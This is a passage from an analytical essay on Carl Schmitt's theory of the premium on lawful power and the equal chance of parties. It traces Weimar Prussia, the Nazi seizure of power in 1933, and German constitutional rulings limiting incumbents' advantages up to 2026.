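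Kirchheimer and Leites object that Schmitt's remedy would leave nobody to check the president. Their objection also applies to vague terms, because weakening parliament and the courts leaves fewer people who can reject the government's interpretation. Scheuerman says Schmitt was wrong to believe that National Socialism could overcome the weaknesses of liberal law.

The best answer to the charge of exaggeration is that a few vague terms in the law are enough to create a large premium. Suppose that ministers issue 1,000 orders in a year and the law clearly settles 990 of them. If the other ten all ban opposition rallies in the month before a vote, the law is 99 per cent determinate, but the opposition has still lost its chance to campaign. Governments choose when to use a vague power, so the doubtful cases may well be concentrated where they matter most. Hart's point can therefore be true of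 the law as a whole even if the few unsettled cases put the opposition at a serious disadvantage.

Delay can also harm a rival when the law is clear. If the police followed orders and no court granted interim relief, the party would have lost its 25 days even if every lawyer in the country had known on day 5 that the ban was illegal. The critics may be right about interpretation, but immediate enforceability would be an advantage even in a legal system with no vague terms.

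Critics can fairly reply that clear law makes delay easier to cure. A judge can suspend a plainly illegal ban within hours, and a police chief may refuse to enforce it. If the ban is merely doubtful, the judge will want more evidence and the police chief will probably obey. Precise law can therefore keep the premium on holding office small if the courts are quick. Schmitt was wrong to treat vagueness as a reason to give up on legal limits, but he was right that those limits are weakest where they depend on the terms a government is most likely to use against its rivals.

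### Obedience and surplus value

Immediate enforcement depends on people as well as rules, because the minister's ban stops nobody unless police officers are willing to block the hall. Schmitt returned to this issue after the war, when he had a personal interest in it.

Günther recounts in *Legalität als Waffe?* (2021) that the Nuremberg prosecutor Robert Kempner asked Schmitt, then in custody, why the top civil servants of the German ministries had followed Hitler. Schmitt published his answer in 1950 as "The Problem of Legality". He wrote that legality had become the way a modern bureaucracy functions, with officials making rules and enforcing them effectively without asking whether the rules were rightful. In a later addition, he called legality Hitler's strongest weapon.

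Günther, a German legal philosopher, thinks this answer portrayed Hitler's officials as victims of legality and helped to excuse Schmitt too. He points out that many German judges, officials and legal scholars had fiercely rejected legal positivism, the doctrine that Schmitt blamed for their obedience. A doctrine they rejected can hardly explain what they did. The objection matters for the premium because it suggests that officials obey for reasons of their own, such as ambition, fear or agreement with the government. Enforcement is then less automatic than Schmitt made it sound, since officials can check a government they disagree with and may go further than their orders when they agree with it.

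Schmitt returned to the premium in "The Legal World Revolution" (1978), written when he was about ninety. It was his last publication, according to Jokubaitis's *The Permanent Legal World Revolution*. The Spanish version, *La revolución legal mundial*, begins with Santiago Carrillo, the leader of the Spanish Communists, who had argued in 1977 that Lenin's violent methods were out of date and that communists in industrial countries should use peaceful, legal ones. Schmitt thought Carrillo had learned from the experience of Mussolini and Hitler.

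The essay gives a new list of premiums. The first is advance obedience to all laws and acts of the state. Another is the distribution of wealth, offices, contracts and subsidies. The last is the interpretation of the new situations that scientific, technical and industrial progress keeps producing.

Schmitt's later account still includes interpretation, but the 1932 examples were mostly about order and danger, while the later ones concern situations that no rule yet covers. Advance obedience roughly combines what he had earlier treated separately as the presumption of legality and immediate enforceability. To explain it, he defined legality as a "formula of obedience", Goethe's phrase for the oath that leads officers in Schiller's play *Wallenstein* to choose the emperor over their general.

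In 1978 Schmitt added the power to distribute. In his 1932 account, each part of the premium on holding power lawfully concerned what a government can do to its rivals by giving orders. A government that hands out jobs and contracts can also gain supporters, without relying on a vague legal term or a disputed order. If a minister opens a new hospital, for example, nobody has a case to bring. The 1978 version is therefore broader but also harder to test, because an unfair advantage is hard to separate from the ordinary rewards of governing well.

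Schmitt called the whole advantage a political surplus value, borrowing Marx's description of capital as value that breeds more value. The comparison fits the distribution of offices best, because the people a government appoints can help keep it in power, and it can then appoint more of them. It fits the rally ban less well, because the minister gains from the ban once, and if her party loses on day 30, the opposition takes over the same statute and police. Marx also explained that the surplus came from the unpaid work of labourers. Schmitt offered no comparable account of what makes political power grow, so "surplus value" is better read as a comparison than as a theory.

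The essay draws a more exact comparison with a Roman legal order called *uti possidetis*, which protected whoever held a piece of land from interference while others disputed the ownership. Schmitt thought all legislation has a similar stabilising effect, which favours the parties in power when the law is made. *Uti possidetis* is close to the presumption of legality, and it shows why that presumption is not simply an abuse. Without some such rule, the stronger claimant could seize the land before a court had heard the case.

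Schmitt wrote that the greatest premium would go to a party that could turn its own basic values into law and so compel its opponents to obey them. In the invented case, that would mean changing the rules of the contest, which goes well beyond banning rallies.

Schmitt later wrote that in the autumn and winter of 1932–33 he had considered it unconstitutional to appoint a Nazi or a Communist as chancellor and hand him the political premiums of office, such as the powers of Article 48. The paragraph from *Legality and Legitimacy* that he quoted in support says only that a constitution's rules for amendment cannot be meant as a legal way to abolish the constitutional system. It does not mention who may become chancellor. Article 48 also gave its powers to the president, so a chancellor could use them only as long as the president signed the decrees. Schmitt joined the Nazi party soon after that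 winter, which is good reason to treat his recollection with caution. It does fit his theory, though. If lawful office gives a party the means to shut out its rivals, those rivals take a serious risk by waiting until it breaks the law.

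## How the chance is closed, and why each side may act first

A party can shut out its rivals with an ordinary majority. Suppose party A has 51 seats in a parliament of 100, party B has 30 and party C has 19. A lacks the two-thirds of votes needed to amend the constitution, but it can pass a statute that makes it a crime to promote B's programme. The police arrest B's leaders, and B's members lose their seats. A now holds 51 of the remaining 70 seats, or 73 per cent, and can amend the constitution. It can lengthen its own term, for example, or make it harder for C to stand.

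The Weimar constitution made this possible. Article 124 protected associations only if their purposes did not break the criminal law, and parliament could change the criminal law by simple majority. Anyone who agreed with Anschütz that every article could be amended had no legal objection to A's later steps either.

In the chapter on the equal chance, Schmitt pictured such a majority entering through the door of legality and then locking it. B's supporters can only hammer on the door from outside, and they look like common criminals when they do. On his theory they no longer have a reason to obey, but they have no lawful way to resist, and A controls the police. A statute guaranteeing the equal chance would not help them, since A's 51 members could repeal it.

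### Who could judge that a majority has closed the chance

A would deny that it had closed B's chance to win power, and would say that B was a criminal conspiracy and that the statute protected the public. Some such statutes do protect the public from criminal conspiracies, so somebody has to decide whether this one does.

If the governing party decides whether a law denies the opposition an equal chance to win power, it is judging its own case. The opposition isn't impartial either, because it has an interest in calling every unwelcome law an attack on its chances. Voters could punish the governing party at the next election, but only if they can still vote for someone else.

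The remaining possibility is a third body that can annul A's statute. Schmitt thought this would end the parliamentary legislative state, because parliament would no longer have the last word on what the law is. He was right that such a state would no longer be a parliamentary legislative state, but whether that matters depends on how much the third body decides. A court that reviewed only whether a law shuts out a rival would leave taxes, schools and most other subjects to the majority. In practice, though, it would have to review more than party bans, because laws on broadcasting, policing and electoral districts also affect who can win.

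Schmitt wanted the president to be the guardian of the constitution. Kelsen argued against him in 1930 that review by judges is the most logical way to keep a government within the law. According to *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* (Dyzenhaus 1997), Kelsen predicted that Schmitt's reasoning would end in an "apotheosis" of Article 48 and would treat parliament itself as the source of danger.

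Judges have their own loyalties. Beck (1959), in *The Death of the Prussian Republic*, describes the German courts of the time as strongly sympathetic to the right. The Weimar constitution also gave the president the task of enforcing the constitutional court's rulings. If he had closed off the equal chance by decree, he would have had to enforce the judgment against that decree.

Still, judges gain less from a wrong decision than the other possible arbiters do. They cannot form a government, whereas the president chose the chancellor and could dissolve parliament. Schmitt's argument shows that a parliament with final authority over everything cannot also guarantee its minorities an equal chance, but it doesn't show that a president would protect that chance better than a court.

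### Admitting or excluding a party that would close the chance

The problem is harder when all parties still have an equal chance to win power but one seems likely to end that chance for the others. If the state lets that party compete, it may win and abolish the contest. If the state excludes it, the state is judging the party's aims, which Schmitt said a neutral legal system cannot do. The excluded voters can also say that they have lost their equal chance, and therefore the reason Schmitt gave them to obey.

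Schmitt thought it absurd to offer every party an equal chance to win power. In the passage Dyzenhaus discusses, Schmitt called it suicidal for a governing party to keep to this principle when its opponent means to destroy parliamentary democracy.

Treating the equal chance as a bargain removes the charge of inconsistency. Each party accepts defeat because the others would accept it too, so a party that intends to keep power forever has no claim to the others' tolerance. A state can then be neutral between high and low taxes without being neutral about whether there will be another election. This seems right, and West Germany's 1949 constitution roughly reflects this position. But the bargain doesn't settle how anyone can know what a party will do once it has won.

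Hitler testified in court in September 1930 that his party would take power only by legal means. A year later the police of Prussia and Hesse seized the so-called Boxheim documents, which they thought showed otherwise. A court found the evidence insufficient. On 13 March 1932 Prussian police raided Nazi offices and homes, saying they had learned of a plan to seize control if Hitler came first in the presidential election without a majority. An official at the American embassy thought the evidence thinner than the police claimed, and Beck also finds the published part of it unconvincing.

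Neither Braun's government in Prussia nor Brüning's in the Reich doubted what the Nazis wanted. Both were right, but they were also the party's rivals and could not prove its aim to a court. Waiting for better proof also gave the party time to grow. The Nazis held six seats in the Prussian parliament elected in 1928, when a ban would have been easy to enforce but hard to justify. By the time the danger was plain, they had millions of voters.

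A state can avoid judging aims by punishing only conduct, such as street violence. Brüning's government tried this in April 1932, when it dissolved the Nazi party's paramilitary forces, the SA and SS. The right complained that the government had spared the Reichsbanner, a paramilitary organisation close to the Social Democrats. Ministers replied that nobody had found the Reichsbanner guilty of causing disturbances. Its leaders announced that they would dissolve its military sections themselves. The government had banned the Communists' equivalent, the Red Front, much earlier. Hindenburg was still troubled and asked why the ban had not covered both sides.

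In June Papen's government lifted the ban on the SA and left the one on the Red Front in place. It then forbade the German states to impose their own bans on the Nazi organisations. A measure against conduct is easier to defend than one against aims, but the next government undid this one within two months. Measures against conduct also do nothing about a party that behaves well until it has won.

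### A model of acting first

Schmitt expected that when each side feared the other would exclude it, both would try to act first. He gave no formula, and the model below is this reference's own. It describes an incumbent that is willing to keep elections open if it can trust its rival to do the same.

Let *p* be the chance that the incumbent loses an open election, and *q* the chance that the rival closes the way back after winning. Let *D* be the incumbent's loss from being shut out for good, and *d* its smaller loss from an ordinary spell in opposition. If the incumbent closes the chance itself, its loss is *c*, which includes strikes, lost supporters and any reluctance to do it.

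If the incumbent keeps the election open, it loses with probability *p*. It then suffers *D* with probability *q* and *d* with probability 1 − *q*. So it does better by closing the chance if

*c* < *p*[*qD* + (1 − *q*)*d*]

With *p* = 0.5, *D* = 10, *d* = 2 and *c* = 2, the right-hand side is 1 + 4*q*, which is more than 2 when *q* is above 0.25. So an incumbent will shut its rival out even if it thinks the rival is 70 per cent likely to play fair (*q* = 0.3).

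The threshold moves a good deal when one of the numbers changes.

| Change from the first case | The incumbent closes the chance if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| It is more likely to lose (*p* = 0.8) | 0.06 |
| It is less likely to lose (*p* = 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Being shut out is worse (*D* = 30) | 0.07 |
| Closing the chance costs more (*c* = 4) | 0.75 |
| Closing the chance costs less (*c* = 1) | 0 |

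The premium affects both *c* and *q*. Vague terms, the presumption of legality and immediate enforceability make it easier for the incumbent to close the chance, so *c* is low. The rival would have the same advantages after winning, so the incumbent has more reason to fear that *q* is high.

A party's estimate of *q* is partly a guess about the other party's fears. Suppose both parties prefer to keep elections open and use the numbers from the first case. Each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is secretly determined to end elections. That is below the threshold, so neither acts. Now suppose the incumbent also thinks that a rival without this aim has a 10 per cent chance of ending elections out of fear. Its estimate rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28, and it acts. A rival that follows this reasoning has grounds to raise its own estimate too, so both parties may race to end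 elections that both wanted to keep open.

The model assumes that closing the chance always works. If it works only half the time, and failure changes nothing else, the threshold in the first case rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Failure would probably also anger the rival, which makes waiting look even better. Nobody can measure *q*, and the estimate comes from the side that wants to justify itself. The model also does not describe a party that wants to abolish elections as an end in itself, since such a party would act even if it did not fear its rival.

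### The Prussian rule change of April 1932

Prussia's governing coalition faced a choice of this kind in the spring of 1932. It consisted mainly of the Social Democrats and the Centre, under the Social Democrat Otto Braun. It controlled a large and efficient police force, which it did not want to hand to the Nazis.

Its opponents had already tried to cut its term short in August 1931, when they forced a plebiscite on dissolving the Prussian parliament, the Landtag. About 9.75 million of some 26 million eligible voters supported dissolution, but the proposal failed because it needed a majority of everyone eligible. Braun's government defended parliamentary government, but it too used the premium of office freely in the campaign. It forbade officials to speak in favour of dissolution, made newspapers print its own explanation and had the police act severely against demonstrations.

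The regular election was due on 24 April 1932. About two weeks beforehand, the outgoing Landtag changed the way it elected the minister-president, the head of the state government. The Prussian constitution said only that the Landtag should elect him without discussion, and left the procedure to the house. Beck gives the two rules:

- Under the old rule, a candidate with a majority on the first vote won. If nobody had one, the house voted again, and the candidate with the most votes won.
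- Under the new rule, a candidate always needed an absolute majority.

The Social Democrats proposed the change, and its purpose was clear at the time. Taranaki Daily News' *Check to Nazi's Hopes* (1932), a cable from Berlin printed in New Zealand, reported that the change had removed the fear of a minority Nazi government in Prussia.

The Nazis then won 162 of the 423 seats and became by far the largest party. A majority was 212.

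| Possible combination | Seats | Compared with the 212 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nazis alone | 162 | 50 short |
| Nazis and German Nationals | 193 | 19 short |
| Social Democrats and Centre | 161 | 51 short |
| Nazis and Communists | 219 | 7 over |
| Nazis and Centre | 229 | 17 over |

Under the old rule, a Nazi candidate backed by the German Nationals could have won the second vote by about 193 to 161. Only the 57 Communists could have stopped him, by voting for a candidate of the Social Democrats, whom they called "Social Fascists". Under the new rule, the Nazis needed the Centre. The two parties discussed a coalition, but the Nazis wanted to govern alone. The Nazis and Communists together had a majority but did not intend to form a government with it.

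Braun's cabinet resigned in May, but the Prussian constitution required it to stay on until the Landtag chose a successor. Hawera Star's *Politics in Prussia* (1932) reported that month that such a provisional government would probably last some time. When the Landtag met on 25 May, the session ended in a brawl between Nazis and Communists. Braun soon took leave for his health. A deputy led the caretaker government, and Carl Severing, the interior minister, kept directing the police.

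The legal case for the change was respectable. Konrad Adenauer, who presided over the chamber of the Prussian provinces and later became West Germany's first chancellor, argued that the old rule itself was unconstitutional. The constitution required a minister-president to have the confidence of the Landtag, and a man chosen by 162 of its 423 members might not have it. A caretaker cabinet was not unusual either, since Bavaria had had one for two years.

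However, the coalition had accepted the old rule for years and dropped it when it expected to lose. Beck thinks the timing greatly weakened the government's moral position, and notes that Braun had doubts. But Beck also considers the prospect of the Nazis controlling the police bad enough to justify extreme measures.

The new rule is better described as delaying the Nazis' chance than as closing it the way A's statute closed B's. It applied to every party, took no votes away from the Nazis and left them two routes to office, a majority of their own or a coalition. But although the rule was lawful and general, the incumbents imposed it for a partisan reason. A party that has just lost an election can hardly be neutral about a rule that keeps it in office, and this one kept in power a cabinet that only about 38 per cent of the new Landtag supported.

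In the model's terms, *p* was high because the coalition expected to lose. It had good reason to think *q* was high as well, and changing a rule of procedure seemed to do it little harm. It misjudged the harm, because the absence of an elected government became one of Papen's two stated reasons for removing the caretakers on 20 July, along with disorder in the streets. The rule kept the Nazis from controlling the Prussian police in the spring, but three months later it helped Papen take control of the force.

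### How both sides used the equal chance in court

Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant who spoke for Prussia before the constitutional court that October, quoted against Schmitt the passage in his new book on how keeping to the principle could be suicidal. Brecht argued that the Nazis meant to keep power forever once they had it, so Prussia had to take every step the law allowed to keep them out. He could also point to Hindenburg, who in August had refused to give Hitler the whole government because Hitler's party intended to use it one-sidedly.

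Schmitt replied for the Reich with his question of who decides whether a party is illegal. He wanted a government independent of the parties to decide. He called the Social Democrats' change of the voting rule a "subterfuge", and their intention to save parliamentary democracy made no difference to him.

Dyzenhaus argues that Brecht reversed the passage's meaning. On his reading, Schmitt wrote that a parliamentary democracy could not defend itself against its enemies, not that it should. It could not because it refuses to distinguish friends from enemies. That reading fits Schmitt's reply, but it does not make Brecht's argument a bad one. Brecht accepted Schmitt's description of the danger and drew the more natural conclusion that the people in danger may use the law to protect themselves.

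Schmitt's question was as fair to ask of Papen as of Prussia, whose governing parties had judged their own cause in April. Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist who spoke for his party's members in the Landtag, pointed out that the Reich government had no mandate from its parliament either. Its independence from the parties also did not make it neutral between them. When Prussia complained that Papen treated the Nazis more gently than the Communists, Schmitt called the comparison of the two insulting and said that the government had merely recognised that millions of Germans supported the Nazi movement. But 2.8 million Prussians had voted Communist in April, and the government he was defending had already decided which large radical party counted as an enemy.

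### How the Nazis closed the chance in 1933

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag two days later. The Nazis therefore fought the election of 5 March with the advantages of office. Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, which gave him control of the police that Braun's coalition had tried to keep from the Nazis. In late February he enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the SA and SS.

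On the night of 27 February someone set fire to the Reichstag building. The next day Hindenburg signed an emergency decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven basic rights the article allowed him to suspend. Papen's government had suspended the same rights in Berlin and Brandenburg on 20 July 1932. The new decree covered the whole country and let the Reich government take over the powers of the states. Police and SA men arrested thousands of Communists.

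The government presented the decree as a pre-emptive defence against Communist violence. That December the supreme court convicted one man of setting the fire and acquitted the four Communists on trial with him. When a government issues such a decree, outsiders cannot easily tell at the time whether it is acting out of fear or only claiming to.

The president was formally entitled to sign the decree. Whether one fire endangered the entire country was open to interpretation, and his government made that judgment. The decree's duration was harder to reconcile with the text, because Article 48 allowed only a temporary suspension of rights and the decree stayed in force until 1945. The Reichstag could have demanded its repeal, but no Reichstag sat until 21 March.

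Despite the arrests and the bans on newspapers and meetings, the Nazis won only 43.9 per cent of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats. They needed their German National allies, who had 52 seats, for a majority. The Communists won 81 seats but could not take them up because their members were in custody, in hiding or abroad. Among the other 566 members, the Nazis had a majority on their own. The arithmetic is the same as A's, except that the police removed the rival before parliament had passed any statute against it.

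On 23 March the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, which allowed the government to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed the two-thirds majorities set by Article 76. SA and SS men stood inside and around the building during the vote. The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with all the votes against coming from Social Democrats. Of their 120 members, 26 were missing, several of them under arrest.

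The act received 444 votes, 68.6 per cent of all 647 members, so it would have passed even if every absent member had come and voted against it. But the arrests still mattered, because they had made the Centre's votes dispensable before the Centre decided how to vote. Its 73 or so members voted for the act after Hitler had made them promises and his followers had made threats. Without them the government had about 370 votes. That was 69 per cent of the 538 members who voted, enough to pass the act, but it would have been only 57 per cent of a full house, short of the two-thirds required.

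The opposition's one other way to block the act was to stay away and deny the house its quorum of 432 members. Göring, who presided, had the rules changed so that members absent without a valid excuse counted as present. The Prussian change of the year before had also altered a parliament's procedure just before a decisive vote, but it required a government to find more support among elected members rather than counting absent members as present.

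The Enabling Act also needed the approval of the Reichsrat. The constitutional court had left Prussia's representation there to Braun's ministers, but Hindenburg took it from them by decree in February 1933. Braun complained to the court again, without effect. By March, Reich commissioners appointed under the fire decree were running several other states. There are thus good legal grounds for calling the act invalid, although no German court was going to rule that it was.

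The rest took less than four months. On 22 June the interior minister banned the Social Democrats from all activity, relying on the fire decree. The remaining parties dissolved themselves within two weeks, under pressure and with some of their officials in custody. On 14 July the government used the Enabling Act to declare the Nazi party the only party in Germany. Anyone who maintained another party or founded a new one faced up to three years in prison. The Enabling Act had forbidden the government to interfere with the Reichstag as an institution, and the government formally complied. The Reichstag continued to exist, but the November election offered voters only one list of candidates.

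Almost every step had a legal form, whether a decree signed by the president, a vote or a ministerial order. Force mostly determined who was free to campaign or attend, and how much the others dared to do. Law and force are hard to separate here, because much of the violence came from men whom Göring had made policemen. Violence alone would probably not have been enough. Hitler had tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923, and the police stopped him in a day. In 1933 the army and the civil service stayed at their posts. It is uncertain how far they did so because the orders looked lawful, since many officers and officials welcomed the new government anyway.

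Schmitt had described a majority that uses statutes to close off its opponents' equal chance to win power. The Nazis began to close it off before they had a majority, using powers they gained through the president. In 1932 Schmitt had wanted the president's government to decide who was an enemy of the constitution. In the first three months of 1933, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor and signed the Reichstag fire decree and the Enabling Act.

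## How German constitutional law has limited the premium since 1949

The Basic Law, which West Germany adopted as its constitution in 1949, gives the president no power to govern by decree. It is also harder to amend than the Weimar constitution. An amendment needs two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag, not just of those present, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. Under Article 79, no majority can amend certain principles, including democracy, so Anschütz's view that parliament can amend every article no longer holds.

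The drafters also provided for a Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in Karlsruhe in 1951 and can annul statutes. In Schmitt's terms, West Germany was therefore never a parliamentary legislative state. Political parties can sue the government or parliament in this court, and often do, claiming a right to an equal chance.

### Where the right came from

The Federal Constitutional Court derived the equal chance of parties, which the Basic Law does not mention, from the freedom to found parties and the equality of votes. Its leading decision, in April 1952, concerned Schleswig-Holstein, where the party of the Danish minority had won 5.5 per cent of the vote in 1950. The state parliament then raised the threshold for winning seats from 5 to 7.5 per cent, and the court struck down the increase.

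Lipphardt (1975), in *Die Gleichheit der politischen Parteien vor der öffentlichen Gewalt*, traces the principle to the Weimar debate in which Schmitt and Kirchheimer took part. In 1952 the court expressly relied on the jurist Ernst Forsthoff, who had called for equal chances of competition in an essay two years earlier. Forsthoff had been Schmitt's student and may well have got the idea from him, but the essay names no source, so it cannot prove the connection. The usual German word for the principle, *Chancengleichheit*, already appears in Kirchheimer and Leites's reply to Schmitt. Lipphardt thinks its present use probably goes back to a 1952 essay that applied it to the Prussian rule change of 1932.

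There is even less evidence that Schmitt's idea of the premium influenced the court. Lipphardt discusses it among the tendencies that dissolve the equal chance, and Voigt also uses Schmitt's phrase, but both are commentators, and neither gives grounds for thinking that the judges took their limits on government from Schmitt. When a ruling reduces one of the advantages he described, the reason may be only that he and the judges were looking at the same problem.

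### Who may call a party illegal

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party in 1949, and in May 1951 it won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony. The federal government asked the court to ban it. Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' conduct show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order".

That phrase is an indeterminate concept, like "public order", so the court had to define it. It listed several principles, including human rights, independent courts and the equal chance of all parties, with a right to form an opposition. It then compared the party's programme, organisation and leading members with those of the Nazi party. In October 1952 it dissolved the party, and the party's members of parliament lost their seats.

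In the earlier example, party A's 51 members did much the same to party B. But in West Germany, the governing parties could only apply for a ban. Six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree to it, and until they do, officials must treat the party as lawful. These rules reduce all three advantages Schmitt described. The court interprets the vague term, the presumption of legality protects the party instead of the government, and a minister cannot close the party's offices while the case is pending. Schmitt had asked in October 1932 who decides whether a party is illegal, and the Basic Law gives that decision to judges.

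The court banned the Communist Party in 1956 and has banned no party since. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* reports that an attempt to ban the neo-Nazi NPD failed in 2017 because the party had too little influence to achieve its aims. Parliament responded that year by amending the constitution to let the court exclude a party from state funding without banning it. The government and both chambers applied to have the NPD excluded in 2019, and on 23 January 2024 the court excluded the party, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

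The test for losing funding is less strict than the test for a ban. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the party must be "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the basic order, but it need not have any prospect of succeeding. The ruling's immediate effect was small. Die Heimat mainly lost tax advantages, because for years it had been too small to receive direct funding, according to JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party* (2024).

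The ruling disadvantaged a rival of the established parties, so it limits the premium only through the procedure, which prevents a finance minister from cutting off an opposition party's money by calling it extremist, even for a month before an election.

### Tax relief and government advertising

In the 1950s, taxpayers could deduct donations to political parties from their taxable income. If a factory owner whose top tax rate was 50 per cent gave his party 10,000 marks, his tax bill fell by 5,000 marks, so the state in effect paid half the donation. A pensioner who paid no income tax and gave 20 marks got nothing back. Donors to every party could use the deduction, but it was worth much more to parties with rich supporters.

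The state of Hesse, led by Social Democrats, challenged the rule, and the court annulled it in June 1958. The judges held that the legislature need not even out existing social differences between parties, but may not make them worse. This comes close to barring majorities from using the law to worsen their rivals' prospects.

The tax deduction is closer to the power to distribute wealth and subsidies, which Schmitt added in 1978, than to the three advantages he listed in 1932. It falls outside those three because it did not depend on a vague term or a disputed order.

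After losing the deduction, the parties in parliament voted themselves money directly. Hesse sued again over 38 million marks in the federal budget for 1965. In the 1966 judgment, printed in APuZ's *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur Parteienfinanzierung* (1966), the court held that political opinion must pass from the people to the organs of the state, not the other way round. It stopped the general subsidy but allowed the state to reimburse reasonable campaign costs.

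The court relied on the same idea to limit government advertising. Before the election of October 1976, the government of Social Democrats and Free Democrats used public money to publish advertisements and brochures praising its record. The Christian Democrats (CDU) sued. In March 1977 the court ruled that a government may inform the public but may not use state resources to campaign for the governing parties. According to the research service of the Bundestag, a government may still explain policy, defend unpopular measures and describe the content of laws in plain language. It must show more restraint as an election approaches, and in the final months it may not publish reports on its achievements.

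This would have stopped much of what Braun's government did in the Prussian campaign of 1931, when it made newspapers print its views. But the ruling came five months after the 1976 election, which the government had won with 253 of 496 seats, and did not change the result. The CDU was in the same position as the party in the rally case that wins in court on day 60.

The ruling was more useful to later challengers, who could sue before the vote. In January 1980, a few months before a state election, opponents of the Saarland government relied on it in the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes, the state's constitutional court. They objected to a government magazine that had cost about 85,000 marks.

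### Ministers who criticise a rival

In November 2015 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) called a demonstration in Berlin under the slogan "Red card for Merkel". The education minister, Johanna Wanka, responded on her ministry's website that the AfD deserved the red card instead. On the day of the demonstration, the court ordered the ministry to take the statement down.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht's final ruling followed in 2018. According to the official headnotes, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), the government must stay neutral between parties even outside election campaigns. A minister's criticism of a political event infringes a party's equal chance if it is likely to keep people away. Ministers may answer criticism of their policies factually, but they have no right to respond to attacks in kind.

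In 2018 the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, told a news agency that the AfD was corroding the state, and his ministry put the interview on its website. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that he was free to say this as a politician, but that posting the interview on the ministry's website had violated the AfD's rights.

In February 2020 the parliament of Thuringia elected a Free Democrat as head of the state government with AfD votes. Chancellor Angela Merkel, on an official visit to South Africa, called this unforgivable and said that the result had to be reversed. In June 2022 the court held, by five votes to three, that she had spoken as chancellor and had violated the AfD's right to an equal chance.

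Judge Astrid Wallrabenstein dissented, arguing that voters know governments consist of party politicians and that courts should control how ministers use public resources rather than what they say. Her view has some force, because Seehofer could lawfully have said the same thing on his party's website, and few readers would have forgotten that he was a minister.

These rulings limit something close to the benefit of the doubt. A press release is not an order, but many people trust a ministry more than they trust a party. The court's speed mattered again. The Wanka order came in time to affect, at most, the last hours of the demonstration. The Thuringian politician announced his resignation within a day of Merkel's statement, but the AfD did not win its case until 28 months later.

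The state can also still officially label a party extremist. The court accepts in principle that domestic intelligence agencies, which answer to interior ministers, may publish reports on extremists. A party can sue over its classification, but officials working under a rival politician make the judgement first.

### A majority that writes the election law

In 2023 the governing Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats changed the law on Bundestag elections. A party needs 5 per cent of the national vote to win seats. Under the old law, a party below that level still received its proportional share if it won at least three constituencies. The new law dropped this exception.

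Two opposition parties had reason to worry. The Left had won only 4.9 per cent in 2021 and owed most of its seats to the exception. The Christian Social Union (CSU), which stands only in Bavaria, had won 45 constituencies but only 5.2 per cent of the national vote. With slightly fewer votes, it would have lost every seat.

The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2024) reports that on 30 July 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the threshold in this form violated electoral equality and the equal chance. A threshold is justified only as far as parliament needs it to function. The CSU always forms a joint group with the CDU in the Bundestag, so excluding the CSU would not prevent fragmentation. According to the court's *The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law* (2024), the threshold still applies under certain conditions. International IDEA's *Germany*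 (2024) explains that a party that wins three constituencies keeps its proportional seats. The court approved the rest of the reform, which included shrinking the Bundestag from 736 to 630 members.

This case comes closest to what Schmitt feared from a majority in parliament, because a general law passed by the correct procedure could have removed two rival parties from parliament. The judges compared the law's effect with its stated purpose, which is easier to examine in court than a motive, so they did not have to decide whether the coalition intended that result. The ruling came seven months before the next election, in which both parties cleared 5 per cent anyway.

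### Rule changes before a challenger can win

Since 2024 several German parliaments have changed their rules as the AfD grew. In Thuringia the AfD won 32 of 88 seats on 1 September 2024 and became the largest party. The parliament's rules gave the largest group the right to propose the president, who chairs debates. The CDU and the BSW, a new left-wing populist party, wanted to let every group nominate a candidate.

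The oldest member willing to serve chairs the first session, and in this case he belonged to the AfD. On 26 September he refused to let the house vote on the rule change before it elected a president. His office was temporary and largely ceremonial, but for a day he used it to impose his own reading of the rules. The CDU asked the state's constitutional court for interim relief, and a day later the court ordered him to allow the vote. On 28 September the house changed the rule and elected a CDU member as president with 54 votes.

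In December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to amend the Basic Law to protect the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's 16 seats, its division into two senates and the judges' single twelve-year terms had been set by ordinary statute, so a bare majority could have added judges or forced some out, as governments in Hungary and Poland had done by various means. These rules are now in the constitution, but the two-thirds majority needed to elect a judge is still set only by statute. The amendment also allows one chamber to elect a judge if the other fails to fill a vacancy in time.

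Saxony-Anhalt changed its rules for electing the parliament's president in April 2026, five months before an election. According to Berliner Morgenpost's *Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), the CDU, Social Democrats, Free Democrats, Left and Greens wanted to keep the AfD from filling the post. The largest group kept the right to nominate first, but the other groups could put up candidates if its nominee was not elected. A reform in 2020 had already removed the two-week deadline for electing a minister-president.

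The AfD won the election on 6 September with 43.8 per cent of the vote, up 23 points, according to the provisional official result in dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Ergebnis* (2026).

| Party | Vote share | Seats (42 needed for a majority) |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 43.8% | 39 |
| CDU | 17.2% | 15 |
| Social Democrats | 9.3% | 8 |
| Greens | 8.9% | 8 |
| Left | 8.6% | 8 |
| BSW | 5.3% | 5 |

The April change made no difference when the new parliament met on 6 October. The AfD's candidate, Tobias Rausch, won on the first ballot with 48 of 82 votes, as Mittelstand-Nachrichten's *AfD-Erfolg* (2026) reports. The AfD and BSW together have only 44 seats, so at least four votes came from outside those two parties.

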